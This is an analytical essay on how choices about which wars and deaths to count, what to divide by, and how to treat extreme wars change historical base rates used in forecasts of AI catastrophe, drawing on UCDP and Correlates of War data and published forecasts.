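# How definitions of war and war deaths change base rates for AI catastrophe

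## How the record of past wars enters forecasts about AI

Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of mass harm often begin with the history of war. Wars are among the better documented forms of mass killing, with records going back several centuries. A forecaster takes a base rate from those records, then adjusts it for whatever AI seems likely to change. That rate depends heavily on definitions: which conflicts count as wars, whose deaths are included, what the researcher divides the deaths by, and how much weight the few largest wars carry.

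An AI catastrophe is mass harm caused by AI systems or their use, but no agreed threshold separates a catastrophe from a bad accident. The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050?" therefore has no historical rate until someone fixes the event, the harm that counts (deaths, money or both), the denominator (per year, per war, per new technology) and the period. The choice of event alone can change the answer greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert gave only a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

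### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often a defined kind of event has happened, per unit of time or per opportunity, in a set of past cases called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a starting point, and the case for doing so comes from research on judgement. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable past cases (the "outside view") tend to be more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner likewise reported that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

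AI that surpasses humans has no past cases, so Freitas-Groff collected classes to which it might loosely belong. One class covers the arrival of newly capable species, especially humans, and the share of other species that died out as a result. Its weighted average over fifty years is 6.69%. Another covers threats that people have seriously proposed could end humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological warfare, and its average is about 0.005%. The first average is more than a thousand times the second, even before considering any arguments about how AI works. Across all the classes, the starting estimates for human extinction from such AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

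Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with its preferred class and neither makes progress. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, since some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

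Historical rates usually come per year, while forecast questions cover a span of years. If the chance of an event in any one year is p, the chance of a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If some kind of war began five times in the past hundred years, its yearly probability p is 5%. The chance of at least one such war over the next twenty years is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. (Adding 5% twenty times would wrongly give 100%.) Many researchers use the Poisson form, 1 − exp(−rate × years), which treats the rate as an expected number of events per year rather than a probability. Here it gives 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. The two forms nearly agree when events are rare, but only the Poisson form works for events that happen several times a year.

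80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile from a career-advice organisation, applies this calculation to wars among the most powerful states. Such wars have broken out about twice a century over the past 500 years, which suggests a 2% chance each year and roughly an 80% chance of at least one by 2100. The count of two comes from historians of "general wars". One of them, Jack Levy, counted only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. Across seven studies with differing definitions, the average is 1.5 per century. The profile is right that the difference hardly matters for its broad point, but using the lower figure reduces the probability from about 79% to about 69%.

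Both formulas assume that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. The profile acknowledges that neither assumption holds for war. A separate estimate by the same author lowers the historical rate to allow for the possibility that major wars have become less likely, and gives a 45% chance of a major great-power war over the following 77 years.

Assuming that years are independent causes errors even in forecasts based on simple counts. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, found twelve years in the past century in which pandemic deaths exceeded 0.0118% of the world's population, the share that would equal one million people in 2029. But bad years come in runs, so deaths rose above that share only four times. The formula gives a 72% chance for the next decade if it uses twelve years in a hundred, and 34% if it uses four outbreaks. The higher figure treats each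 year of a long pandemic as an independent event, and a forecaster who counts each year of a long war separately makes the same mistake.

### War as a route to harm, and war as a starting estimate

War data enter AI forecasts in two distinct roles, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

AI can do harm through war. The event to forecast is then AI-enabled conflict, meaning organised violence between human groups in which AI materially affects the start, conduct or scale of the fighting. A forecaster multiplies the chance of a war, the chance that AI materially affects it, and the chance that such a war passes the chosen threshold of harm. Forecasters can estimate the first from the record of past wars, which also provides some evidence about the third but very little about the second.

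Samotsvety's forecasters relied partly on past wars to estimate how likely war was to cause more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. One counted the world wars as two cases in a century, which converts to about 18% for a decade. That forecaster also estimated a 15% chance of a conflict over Taiwan and a 40% chance that it would reach a million deaths, which multiply to 6%. The group's combined figure for war was 23% in its summary table and 25% in the discussion below it, not far from the crude historical rate.

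However, the historical rate may not hold once advanced AI arrives. Another of the group's forecasters put a 40% chance on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years, and put the chance of a war on this scale at 60% if it arrives and 25% if it doesn't. Together these give a 39% chance of such a war, about double the rate from the two world wars. The 80,000 Hours profile gives several reasons the rate might rise. Leaders who expect a rival to gain a decisive economic or military lead from AI may prefer to strike first. Militaries may also feel pressure to put AI into nuclear command systems, where unexpected behaviour could start a war by accident. Faster fighting would leave less time to negotiate an end to a war. None of this comes with a measured effect size, so the adjustment is a judgement.

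War deaths also serve as a starting estimate for human-made catastrophes, including ones that involve AI, even if none of the wars in the data did. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) took yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population and concluded that they imply an extremely small chance of extinction. The paper argues that it would take "extraordinary evidence" to move far from that estimate for an AI, biological or nuclear conflict. Grilo points out that weapons improved enormously over those six centuries, so new technology alone does not show that the record no longer applies.

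A commenter on Grilo's earlier post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, tested its reasoning with a parody. The parody was that machines kill few people relative to the world's population, through traffic and factory accidents for example, so AI, being a machine, is very unlikely to kill everyone. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, but held that past wars are a far better guide to future wars than car accidents are to advanced AI. However, Grilo then placed the main danger from advanced AI in a different class, species facing a new competitor. That concession leaves war deaths as a starting estimate for a war fought with AI, but gives them little bearing on harm an AI system does outside any war.

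Mixing the two roles leads to double counting. Samotsvety let one event count under every heading it fits, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count as AI, as biological weapons and as world war. Adding the group's 10% for AI to its 23% for war therefore counts some of the same futures twice. One forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars belonged under AI, while another did not know whether they did. Individual estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%, and part of that spread may reflect different readings of the question as well as different views of the danger.

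### Why a few wars dominate the total

A few extreme wars account for much of the total number of war deaths, a pattern statisticians call a fat-tailed distribution. Adding one world war to a hundred ordinary wars can therefore double the mean number of deaths. Most everyday averages are more stable. For example, the mean height of a hundred people barely changes when one very tall person joins the group.

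The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates this with 95 wars between states since 1816, from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset. The median war had 8,000 battle deaths, while the mean was 334,000, about 40 times as many. World War II, with almost 17 million, accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the mean would fall to about 160,000, still about 20 times the median.

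Deaths are similarly concentrated in Grilo's longer series, which scales up the incomplete early records to allow for missing deaths. In 22% of the years from 1400 to 2000, conflict killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Those years account for 76% of the total toll when each year's deaths are measured as a share of the people alive.

An average of this sort is unreliable because it depends on whether the period happens to include one of the largest wars. In 1913, a correctly calculated average of the nineteenth century's wars would have been a poor guide to the next thirty years. Quiet periods are not much more informative. In a review of the war literature in *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Pasquale Cirillo argues that the gaps between large conflicts are so long that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. The many small wars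 provide plenty of cases for estimating whether any war will start, but nearly all the evidence relevant to catastrophe comes from a handful of very large ones.

### Who uses these rates

Forecasting groups and platforms use war rates most openly, because their questions need explicit numbers. Samotsvety produced its estimates partly to inform Sentinel, a project that works to avert or contain emerging catastrophes. Risk researchers such as Grilo use war rates to judge how much of the danger to humanity comes from war, and 80,000 Hours uses them to advise people on which problems to work on. Writing meant for policymakers can instead take its probabilities from expert judgement, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does. That paper highlights the need for enforceable rules and international coordination, and its examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million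 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

### Four choices behind the number

However forecasters use the data, the base rate depends mostly on four choices: what kind of event to count, which deaths to include, what denominator to use, and how to treat extreme cases.

Similar-sounding questions can get very different forecasts because they define war differently. In March 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, defined as a war that killed more than 10 million people and involved a large part of the world's economy or population. Its median date for the next great-power war was 2048, or roughly even odds over nearly the same period. But that question required only that two of the ten biggest military spenders be at war, and occupied territory with 250 casualties was enough to qualify. Some mass killing may also fall outside definitions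 of war. One Samotsvety forecaster brought up the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days, most of them civilians killed outside combat.

The measured size of a war depends on which deaths the count includes. World War II, the deadliest war on record, had about 17 million battle deaths in the Correlates of War data and about 66 million deaths in all. It therefore meets a threshold of 20 million only if the count includes more than battle deaths.

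The ranking of wars can change depending on whether deaths are counted in absolute terms or relative to population. World War II is the worst war since 1816 by severity, the absolute number of deaths. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 is the worst by intensity, deaths divided by the combined population of the countries fighting, with 30 soldiers killed for every 1,000 citizens. As a share of everyone alive, World War II killed about 3%, and the conquests of Genghis Khan perhaps 9.5%. A fixed death threshold also becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. A million deaths was about 0.055% of the world's population in 1914 and is about 0.012% today.

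A forecaster must decide whether the largest wars on record are flukes, representative of how bad wars can get, or a hint that even larger wars are possible. Grilo fitted 111 types of statistical curve to the worst years of a single record. The resulting estimates of the yearly chance of human extinction ranged from zero at the 5th percentile to about 5% at the 95th. Grilo rejects the top of that range because, at a 5% risk every year, humanity would almost certainly not have survived from 1400 to 2000.

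## Conflict databases and what they count as a war

Most forecasters take their definition of war from the database of past conflicts they use. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) covers conflicts involving governments from 1946 onwards and is updated every year. The Correlates of War project (COW) lists wars since 1816. UCDP counts a conflict once 25 people have died in a year, while COW requires 1,000 deaths. The two also differ over whose deaths count, when the year begins, who may fight and what makes a state. Each of these rules changes the number of events that go into a base rate.

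### How UCDP admits a conflict

The current *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines a state-based conflict as an open disagreement between two sides, at least one of them a government, over who governs a country or controls a territory. The two sides must use arms against each other, and the fighting must kill at least 25 people in a calendar year. Arms include sticks, fire and water as well as manufactured weapons, so whether a conflict counts does not depend on the technology used.

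The 25 deaths must come from a single pair of opponents, which UCDP calls a dyad. If a government fights two rebel groups and each fight kills 20 people, UCDP records no conflict that year, although 40 people have died. The deaths must also fall within one calendar year, so 30 deaths spread from November to February may leave both years below the threshold. A single event can be enough, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was in 1998.

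Rebels must have an organisation and a name, so spontaneous violence does not qualify. UCDP counts conflicts by what is in dispute. It records one civil conflict over a government in a given year, however many groups are trying to overthrow that government, and a separate conflict for each disputed territory.

UCDP defines a state as a recognised government that controls a territory, or an unrecognised one that does, provided no recognised government that previously controlled the territory disputes its sovereignty. In practice, UCDP uses a standard list of countries with more than 250,000 inhabitants. It counts whoever controls the capital as the government.

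UCDP classifies conflicts by who is fighting. An interstate conflict has governments on both sides, and an intrastate conflict is between a government and rebels. If foreign troops join an intrastate conflict, UCDP relabels it "internationalized" but still treats it as a civil conflict. A fourth type, "extrasystemic", covers states fighting to keep control of territories that are outside the state system, mostly colonies. UCDP uses "war" only as a level of intensity, for conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year, so the same conflict can be a war one year and a "minor" conflict the next.

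Pettersson's *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (2026) defines battle deaths as those caused directly by combat. These include civilians who die in crossfire or in the bombing of a city, but not people who die of hunger or disease. UCDP records deliberate killings of civilians in a separate dataset on one-sided violence. Pettersson's *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (2026) sets the threshold for that dataset at 25 civilians killed in a year by one government or organised group. Another UCDP dataset covers non-state conflict, meaning fights between organised groups when neither is a government, also with a minimum of 25 deaths.

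### How COW admits a war

COW defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. According to Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, the twelve months run from the day the war began, so a winter war can qualify even if neither calendar year has 1,000 deaths. The count excludes civilians but includes soldiers who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone.

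UCDP and COW therefore count different deaths toward their 1,000-death thresholds. An air campaign that kills 900 combatants and 5,000 civilians in a year would be a war under UCDP's definition but not under COW's. A conflict in which an army loses 600 soldiers in battle and 600 to typhoid would meet COW's threshold but not UCDP's.

COW also requires both sides to be capable of "effective resistance". *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023) traces this condition to the wish to exclude massacres and one-sided state killing. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths.

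COW's test of statehood is stricter than UCDP's and changes over time. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) requires a state to have more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. From 1920 on, it requires either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or 500,000 people and missions from two major powers. The list has some exceptions based on judgement. It excludes Manchukuo, which Japan controlled, and includes Outer Mongolia, which only one major power, the Soviet Union, recognised.

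These cut-offs can determine how a database classifies a very large war. According to the codebook, a minimum population of one million would have excluded Paraguay for the whole period up to 1919. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70, the worst interstate war since 1816 by intensity, would then have counted as a war between states and a "nonstate" opponent, and would not appear in a list of interstate wars.

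COW has nine types of war in four groups: between states, between a state and an outside opponent that is not a state, within a state, and between non-state groups outside any one state. A war can belong to only one type at a time. COW chooses the type by who does most of the fighting, which it measures by deaths inflicted rather than deaths suffered. A state that bombs from a distance and loses few people can therefore count as the main combatant.

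If the main combatants change, COW records the war as over and lists a new one under another type, which is why it has a Vietnam War "phase 2", dated 1965–1975. A war also ends when a year passes with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, and renewed fighting after that counts as a new war. A long conflict with lulls can therefore count as several wars in a base rate, even though an equally long conflict without them counts as one.

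COW's counts of past wars have changed as its rules were revised. Older editions separated a state's core from its periphery and treated revolts in the periphery as international wars. When COW dropped that distinction, thirty wars, including the Greek revolt of 1821 and the Texan war of 1835, moved into the category of wars within states. COW also used to count only the state's own losses in colonial and imperial wars, partly because records of the other side's dead were poor. Many more of these wars passed 1,000 deaths once COW included the opponents' losses, an increase Sarkees calls significant. A forecaster who compared the number of colonial wars in an old edition with the number in a new one would see a rise caused entirely by the rule change.

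Ten wars in COW's interstate data have battle deaths that add up to exactly 1,000 or 1,001, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_war_inter*, a file in a software package for conflict researchers. A plausible explanation is that coders had already decided the event was a war and entered the minimum. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A deeper look at interstate war data*, rebuilt the list under COW's rules, corrected what they describe as a high number of coding errors, and extended it to 2013. They also compiled a version with a threshold of 500 deaths. COW's interstate list ends in 2007, according to the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816*, so a rate calculated from it omits the war between Russia and Ukraine.

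### What the 2025 figures show

UCDP's data for 2025 support different headlines depending on the measure. The figures below come from Uppsala University's *UCDP* release on that year and from Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026), an annual Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on the same data.

| Measure | 2025 | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflicts (25 or more battle deaths) | 65 | Most since 1946 |
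| Interstate conflicts (25 or more battle deaths) | 8 | Most since 1946 |
| Wars (1,000 or more battle deaths) | 13 | Most since 1992 |
| Deaths in state-based conflict | about 153,000 | Fewer than in 2021, 2022 or 2024 |
| Deaths in one-sided violence | about 76,500 | Most since 1994 |
| Deaths in non-state conflict | about 14,500 | Fewest since 2013 |
| Deaths in all organised violence | about 244,600 | Second-highest since the 1994 genocide in Rwanda |

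The record number of conflicts is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, or 62% of all deaths in state-based conflict. The other 64 conflicts killed about 58,000 people in total, and 52 of them had too few deaths to count as wars. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. Myanmar alone had five, because each territorial dispute counts as a separate conflict.

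NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists the eight interstate conflicts: Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's separate conflicts with Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the fighting between Yemen's Houthi movement and the United States and Britain. The last counts as interstate, even though it looks like a state fighting a rebel group, because the Houthis hold Sanaa and UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government. Several of the eight belong to one regional crisis in the Middle East, so treating them as eight independent outbreaks would overstate how much evidence they provide about the risk of war elsewhere.

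The number of interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. The rise is steep but starts from a very small number, and the threshold of 25 deaths includes border clashes as well as full invasions. UCDP also leaves out unclear cases, according to Pettersson's codebook, so a small conflict in a poor country in the 1950s is less likely to appear than one in a rich country in the 1990s. Some of the long rise in the number of conflicts since the 1950s may therefore reflect better reporting.

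PRIO's account of 2025 differs from Uppsala's in several places, but their rankings of the year are consistent. Uppsala calls it the second-bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide, and PRIO calls it the third-deadliest since 1989. PRIO's ranking includes 1994, the year of the genocide, while Uppsala's starts after it. Both place 2025 behind 2022. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, reports that organised violence killed 310,000 people in 2022. NPR overlooks that year when it says deaths in 2025 were the highest since 1994.

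A more important difference is that PRIO's release describes all 245,000 deaths as "battle-related", although the total includes the 76,500 civilians who died in one-sided violence, which UCDP's codebook explicitly separates from battle. A forecaster who used 245,000 as the number of battle deaths in state-based conflict would overestimate that number by 60%.

The label also hides a slight fall in deaths in battle. PRIO reports that "battle deaths" rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025. Deaths in one-sided violence rose by about 62,000, more than the total increase of 57,000, so all other deaths together must have fallen. Rustad's own figures show that deaths in state-based conflict were higher in 2024. The total rose because of massacres in Sudan, above all after a paramilitary force took the city of El Fasher.

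Two smaller discrepancies remain. The web abstract for PRIO's *Conflict trends* gives "more than 255,000 fatalities" without explanation. The three components add up to about 244,000, so the higher figure is probably a mistake or comes from an earlier version of the data. Rustad also writes that the 65 conflicts were six more than in any previous year, which implies an earlier peak of 59, but Uppsala University's *UCDP* release on 2024 reported 61 for that year. UCDP revises its data annually, and a later correction to the 2024 count would explain the difference.

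### How the category changes the rate

None of the 2025 counts measures how often wars begin. UCDP counts active conflicts, so it counts the war between Russia and Ukraine again every year the war continues. Forecasting whether a war will start requires the number of onsets, with each counted once.

COW's interstate list, the source of the 95 wars in 80,000 Hours' figures, does count each war once. The first began in 1823 and the last in 2003. Dividing 95 by the 180 years between them gives about 0.53 wars a year. (The list actually covers 1816 to 2007, and dividing by those 192 years gives 0.49. The quiet years at either end are evidence too, so the lower figure is the better one, though the difference is small.)

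For great-power wars, two a century gives 0.02 a year. The Poisson formula then gives the chance of at least one onset in ten years:

Interstate war: 1 − exp(−0.53 × 10) = 99.5%

Great-power war: 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10) = 18%

At historical rates, the chance of at least one new interstate war in a decade is about 99.5%, while the chance of a great-power war is about 20%. Either figure could be given as the probability of war in the next ten years. The first is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, however, because the median war on COW's list killed 8,000 people in battle. A forecaster who multiplies the 99.5% figure by a high chance that AI takes part in the war has estimated the probability of an AI-enabled conflict of almost any size, not of mass death.

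The unit a database counts matters as much as the category of war it covers. COW's main list has one entry for World War II, while a list of pairs of countries at war has well over a hundred entries for it. A long dispute among economists and political scientists centered on which of these units to use.

### Are conflicts between states becoming more frequent?

Harrison and Wolf (2011) opened *The Frequency of Wars* by stating that wars are becoming more frequent. Their data came from COW's Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers confrontations between states, from threats to full war. For each year from 1870 to 2001, they counted the pairs of countries in which at least one side had displayed or used force against the other. The number grew by about 2% a year. It spiked in the two world wars and dipped between them, but after 1945 it returned to the path it had followed before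 1914.

The United States took part in 9% to 11% of the pairwise conflicts in each period, and leaving it out did not change the trend. Poorer countries started disputes about as often as richer ones.

Harrison and Wolf then divided the number of conflicts by the number of pairs of states that could have fought. The world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. The number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n states, therefore grew about seventeenfold, from around 1,000 to over 17,000. The number of conflicts grew 2% a year, or about thirteenfold over 131 years. The chance of conflict for any given pair shows no upward trend, and was lower in 2001 than in the 1870s.

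The paper argues that this is not reassuring, because all those states share one planet and the total number of conflicts is what should worry people. It also presents the number of states as part of the explanation, since new states often come out of wars and gain the capacity to fight their neighbours.

Gleditsch and Pickering (2013), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, answered that the claim was wrong and that wars between states, defined by the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, had become rarer. They argued that the disputes in the dataset "cannot be interpreted as 'wars'". In some, coastguards seized fishing boats. Only 313 (about 20%) of the 1,553 disputes in which a state used force short of war have any recorded deaths.

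They also believed that the dataset gave minor events too much weight. World War II has a single entry of its own, while disputes over the Spratly Islands, a few square kilometres of land in the South China Sea, have twelve. The early record is also less complete, because minor incidents left fewer sources and COW's criteria for statehood excluded many political entities outside Europe until the 1920s.

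In their reply, also called *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2012) conceded that they should have written "conflict" or "dispute" instead of "war". Their data contained 107 wars, 1,553 lesser uses of force and 569 displays of force, so about one event in twenty was a war. They still argued that the lesser events were serious. Both sides acted in more than half of the uses of force short of war. Those without recorded deaths included Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states. Of 164 such disputes between 1992 and 2001, 49 had descriptions mentioning fish or boats, but 109 mentioned troops, attacks, bombs, killing or similar words.

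They replied that counting by pairs already gives large wars a large share of the count. World War II counts as 155 pairs, 126 from seven Axis countries fighting eighteen opponents and the rest from countries changing sides. At least 30 related disputes have their own entries. They accepted that COW's test of statehood left out some early conflicts, but found that wars and uses of force still trended upward when they excluded the years before 1914. They answered the criticism that the data miss minor incidents by noting that such incidents make up a larger share of recorded disputes in the late nineteenth century than later. This reply is weaker than the others because the true share in the late nineteenth century could have been even higher.

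For setting a base rate, Gleditsch and Pickering have the stronger argument about wars. Nineteen out of twenty events in Harrison and Wolf's series are not wars, so the series cannot show that wars are becoming more frequent, and Harrison and Wolf accepted that the number of wars had been flat or falling. But a forecaster also needs to consider their point that the total number of incidents can rise even as the risk for each pair of countries falls, because there are now so many more pairs.

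### Which pairs belong in the denominator

Harrison and Wolf's reply shows how a small risk per pair of countries adds up. Between 1992 and 2001 the world had on average 187 countries and 38 pairwise conflicts a year. Assuming democracies never fight each other, a pair with at least one non-democracy had about a 0.3% chance of conflict in a year. A new non-democratic state would form 187 such pairs, so its chance of at least one conflict in its first year would be 1 − (1 − 0.003)^187, or 43%. A new democracy would form such pairs only with the 92 non-democracies, so its chance would be 24%.

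The calculation treats every pair of countries as equally likely to fight, which is untrue. Most of the 17,000 pairs are like Bolivia and Laos, with no shared border, no quarrel and no means of reaching each other, and including them lowers the average. For the United States and China, a rate of 0.3% a year would mean a 3% chance of even a display of force in ten years. That is far too low for two countries whose ships and aircraft regularly confront each other.

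In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller proposed a narrower measure that counts only uses of force in which both sides fire. This excludes most seizures of fishing boats and other one-sided incidents. Braumoeller divided the count by the number of "politically relevant" pairs of states, with each pair weighted by how relevant it is. Neighbours get more weight than distant countries, and a pair gets more weight if it includes a great power. The United States and China therefore have a large weight as a pair, compared with almost none for Bolivia and Laos.

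This measure addresses the worst problem on each side of the earlier dispute. A new small island state no longer lowers the rate of conflict by adding nearly two hundred pairs of states that would never fight, and a fishing dispute no longer counts as much as an exchange of fire. However, someone has to choose the weights, and the measure still counts clashes, most of which never become wars. Using this measure, Braumoeller found no lasting decline in conflict over two centuries, which bears on whether large wars have become rarer.

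### Matching the category to the forecast

A forecast of war between the United States and China can start from the rate of great-power wars, 18% a decade, but that rate covers war between any of the great powers. Seven great powers would make 21 pairs, so if each war involved one pair and the risk were spread evenly, each pair would have about a 1% chance of war per decade. The United States and China are far more likely to fight than Britain and France, so a starting estimate for them should be between 1% and 18%. The historical count alone cannot narrow that range. A measure weighted by relevance, such as Braumoeller's, helps, and the rest depends on judgement about the rivalry.

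How a war between the United States and China started would affect how the databases recorded it. Both COW and UCDP list Taiwan as a state separate from China from 1949, so a Chinese attack on Taiwan could count as an interstate war even if the United States stayed out. If American troops defended Taiwan, UCDP could record the United States as a secondary party on Taiwan's side. Under UCDP's rules, a secondary party does not form a new dyad, so the dataset might not show a conflict between the United States and China even if their forces were killing each other. COW's separate data on warring pairs would include the two countries once each had deployed 1,000 troops in battles against the other or lost 100 people in those battles. A forecast question avoids this problem if it names the two countries and sets a number of deaths in fighting between their forces.

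A forecast of civil war should use UCDP's intrastate conflicts, including those that foreign troops have joined. They made up 57 of the 65 conflicts in 2025, but that figure also counts active conflicts rather than new ones. The denominator should be countries rather than pairs of countries, and the forecaster has to decide what counts as a beginning. UCDP treats a conflict as the same one however long it lies dormant, but records a new "episode" if fighting resumes after at least one inactive year. To estimate the chance of war in a country that has been at peace for generations, the forecaster should count only first outbreaks. For a country with a recent ceasefire, episodes are more informative. COW's list of civil wars suits a forecast about large ones, although it excludes revolts that the army crushed without effective resistance. A coup that killed fewer than 25 people would appear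 in neither database.

Forecasters who want a base rate for mass killing by governments need UCDP's data on one-sided violence, because COW deliberately excludes massacres. The headline total would mislead them, because governments killed almost 5,900 of the 76,500 civilians who died in one-sided violence in 2025, or about 8%. Non-state forces in Sudan killed most of the rest. In an interview carried by KETR (2026), a public radio station, Therese Pettersson of UCDP gave as examples of government killing Syria, for massacres on the coast and in the south, and Tanzania, for violence against protesters after its October election. UCDP records whether each perpetrator is a government, so forecasters can count government killings separately.

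UCDP leaves out extrajudicial killings in custody, which is a serious gap for forecasts about an AI-equipped government turning on its own population. If a government shoots a thousand protesters in the street, UCDP counts them, but not if the government arrests them first and kills them in prison. Civilians who die when a government bombs a rebel-held town are counted separately, as battle deaths. A forecast would need to cover all three kinds of killing.

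The series also begins in 1989 and contains one government-led killing on the scale of Rwanda. One case in 37 years gives a rate of 2.7% a year, or about 24% for the next decade, but a rate based on one event could easily be several times too high or too low. The Khmer Rouge killings in Cambodia ended in 1979, ten years before the series starts. Many of those victims died in prisons, so the custody rule might have excluded some of those deaths even if the series had started earlier.

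## Estimates of the dead: combatants, civilians and indirect deaths

A death that clearly meets a database's rules is still counted only if someone finds out about it. Much of the killing in war happens where reporters cannot go, governments often hide their own losses, and the offices that register deaths in peacetime may stop working. Researchers estimate unrecorded deaths in several ways, and their totals for the same war can differ by a factor of four or more.

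### What the figures measure

Estimates differ partly because they count different kinds of deaths. Direct deaths are caused by violence. UCDP's battle deaths are a narrower category that excludes the deliberate killing of civilians. Excess deaths include both direct deaths and deaths from hunger, disease or lack of medical care caused by the war.

Casualty figures differ from death tolls because they include the wounded. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered 1.2 million battle casualties in its war with Ukraine, including 325,000 killed, and that Ukraine had suffered 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 killed, DW reports. Together, the two armies had an estimated 1.7 to 1.8 million casualties but 425,000 to 465,000 deaths. A forecaster who mistook casualties for deaths would think the war had passed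 a threshold of a million deaths, when the estimated total was less than half that.

### Counting deaths from reports

UCDP's coders start with global newswires and the BBC's translations of local news, then consult local media, aid organisations' reports, books and social media. They record each incident separately and add up the deaths to produce a best, a low and a high estimate for each conflict. If sources disagree and none seems more reliable, the coders usually use the lower number in the best estimate. Pettersson writes that the true toll could exceed even the high estimate but is very unlikely to be below the best one. Errors in the best estimate are therefore mostly undercounts, and the range is not a confidence interval.

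Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, tried to measure that error by asking the coders how many people had probably died in an event, given the number UCDP had recorded, and fitting a probability distribution to the answers. For events with one recorded death, the answers implied under-reporting of about 100%, or an average true toll of about two. For events with 100 recorded deaths, they implied about 30%, and above 23,000 recorded deaths the coders thought UCDP's figures were slightly too high.

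The size of the correction thus depends on how a war was fought. For 10,000 recorded deaths, the estimated true toll would be about 20,000 if each person was killed in a separate incident, but about 13,000 if they died in a hundred incidents of a hundred deaths each. These estimates reflect the coders' beliefs, which the researchers did not check against known tolls, and they cover only incidents that UCDP knew about.

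The coders never learn of many incidents. Vesco and colleagues cite a study that compared UCDP's events in Afghanistan with the American military's log and found only 53% of events in both. Another study found that international news reported 28.5% of the deadly attacks that Afghan insurgents started in 2008. In Colombia, up to 30% of killings of trade unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. Coverage also varies over time and between areas, as researchers found in Syria, so an increase in recorded deaths can come from better reporting.

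Reports often don't show whether the dead were combatants or civilians. For the war in Gaza in 2024, Uppsala University identified 2% of the dead as members of a warring party and 48% as civilians. The other half were unidentified, so combatants could have made up anything from 2% to 52% of the recorded dead. This does not affect UCDP's total, but a count of combatants alone, such as COW's, would have to rely on a guess.

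Battle deaths alone can greatly understate the number of people killed in a war, as Sudan in 2025 shows. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) gives UCDP's figure of 12,200 deaths in fighting between the government and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). This made it the third-deadliest state-based conflict of the year, behind Gaza with 14,400. That figure for Sudan excludes the tens of thousands of civilians the RSF killed at El Fasher.

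### Official records and matched lists

Armies usually know their own losses best, but they have reasons not to publish them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in December 2024 that about 43,000 Ukrainian military personnel had died since the full-scale invasion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 100,000 Russian soldiers confirmed dead in Ukraine war* (2025). The low end of CSIS's later range is more than twice that number. Vesco and colleagues cite a comparison of almost 5,000 reports of losses in the war, which concluded that Russia under-reports its own deaths by 30% and that both sides exaggerate the other's.

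Independent researchers can get around official secrecy by comparing incomplete lists of the dead. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 people are on both. The second list includes half the people on the first. If it was equally likely to include any victim, its 500 names are half of all the dead, and the total is 1,000:

total deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

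The two lists name 800 different people, so an estimated 200 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. If both lists mostly cover cities, for example, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

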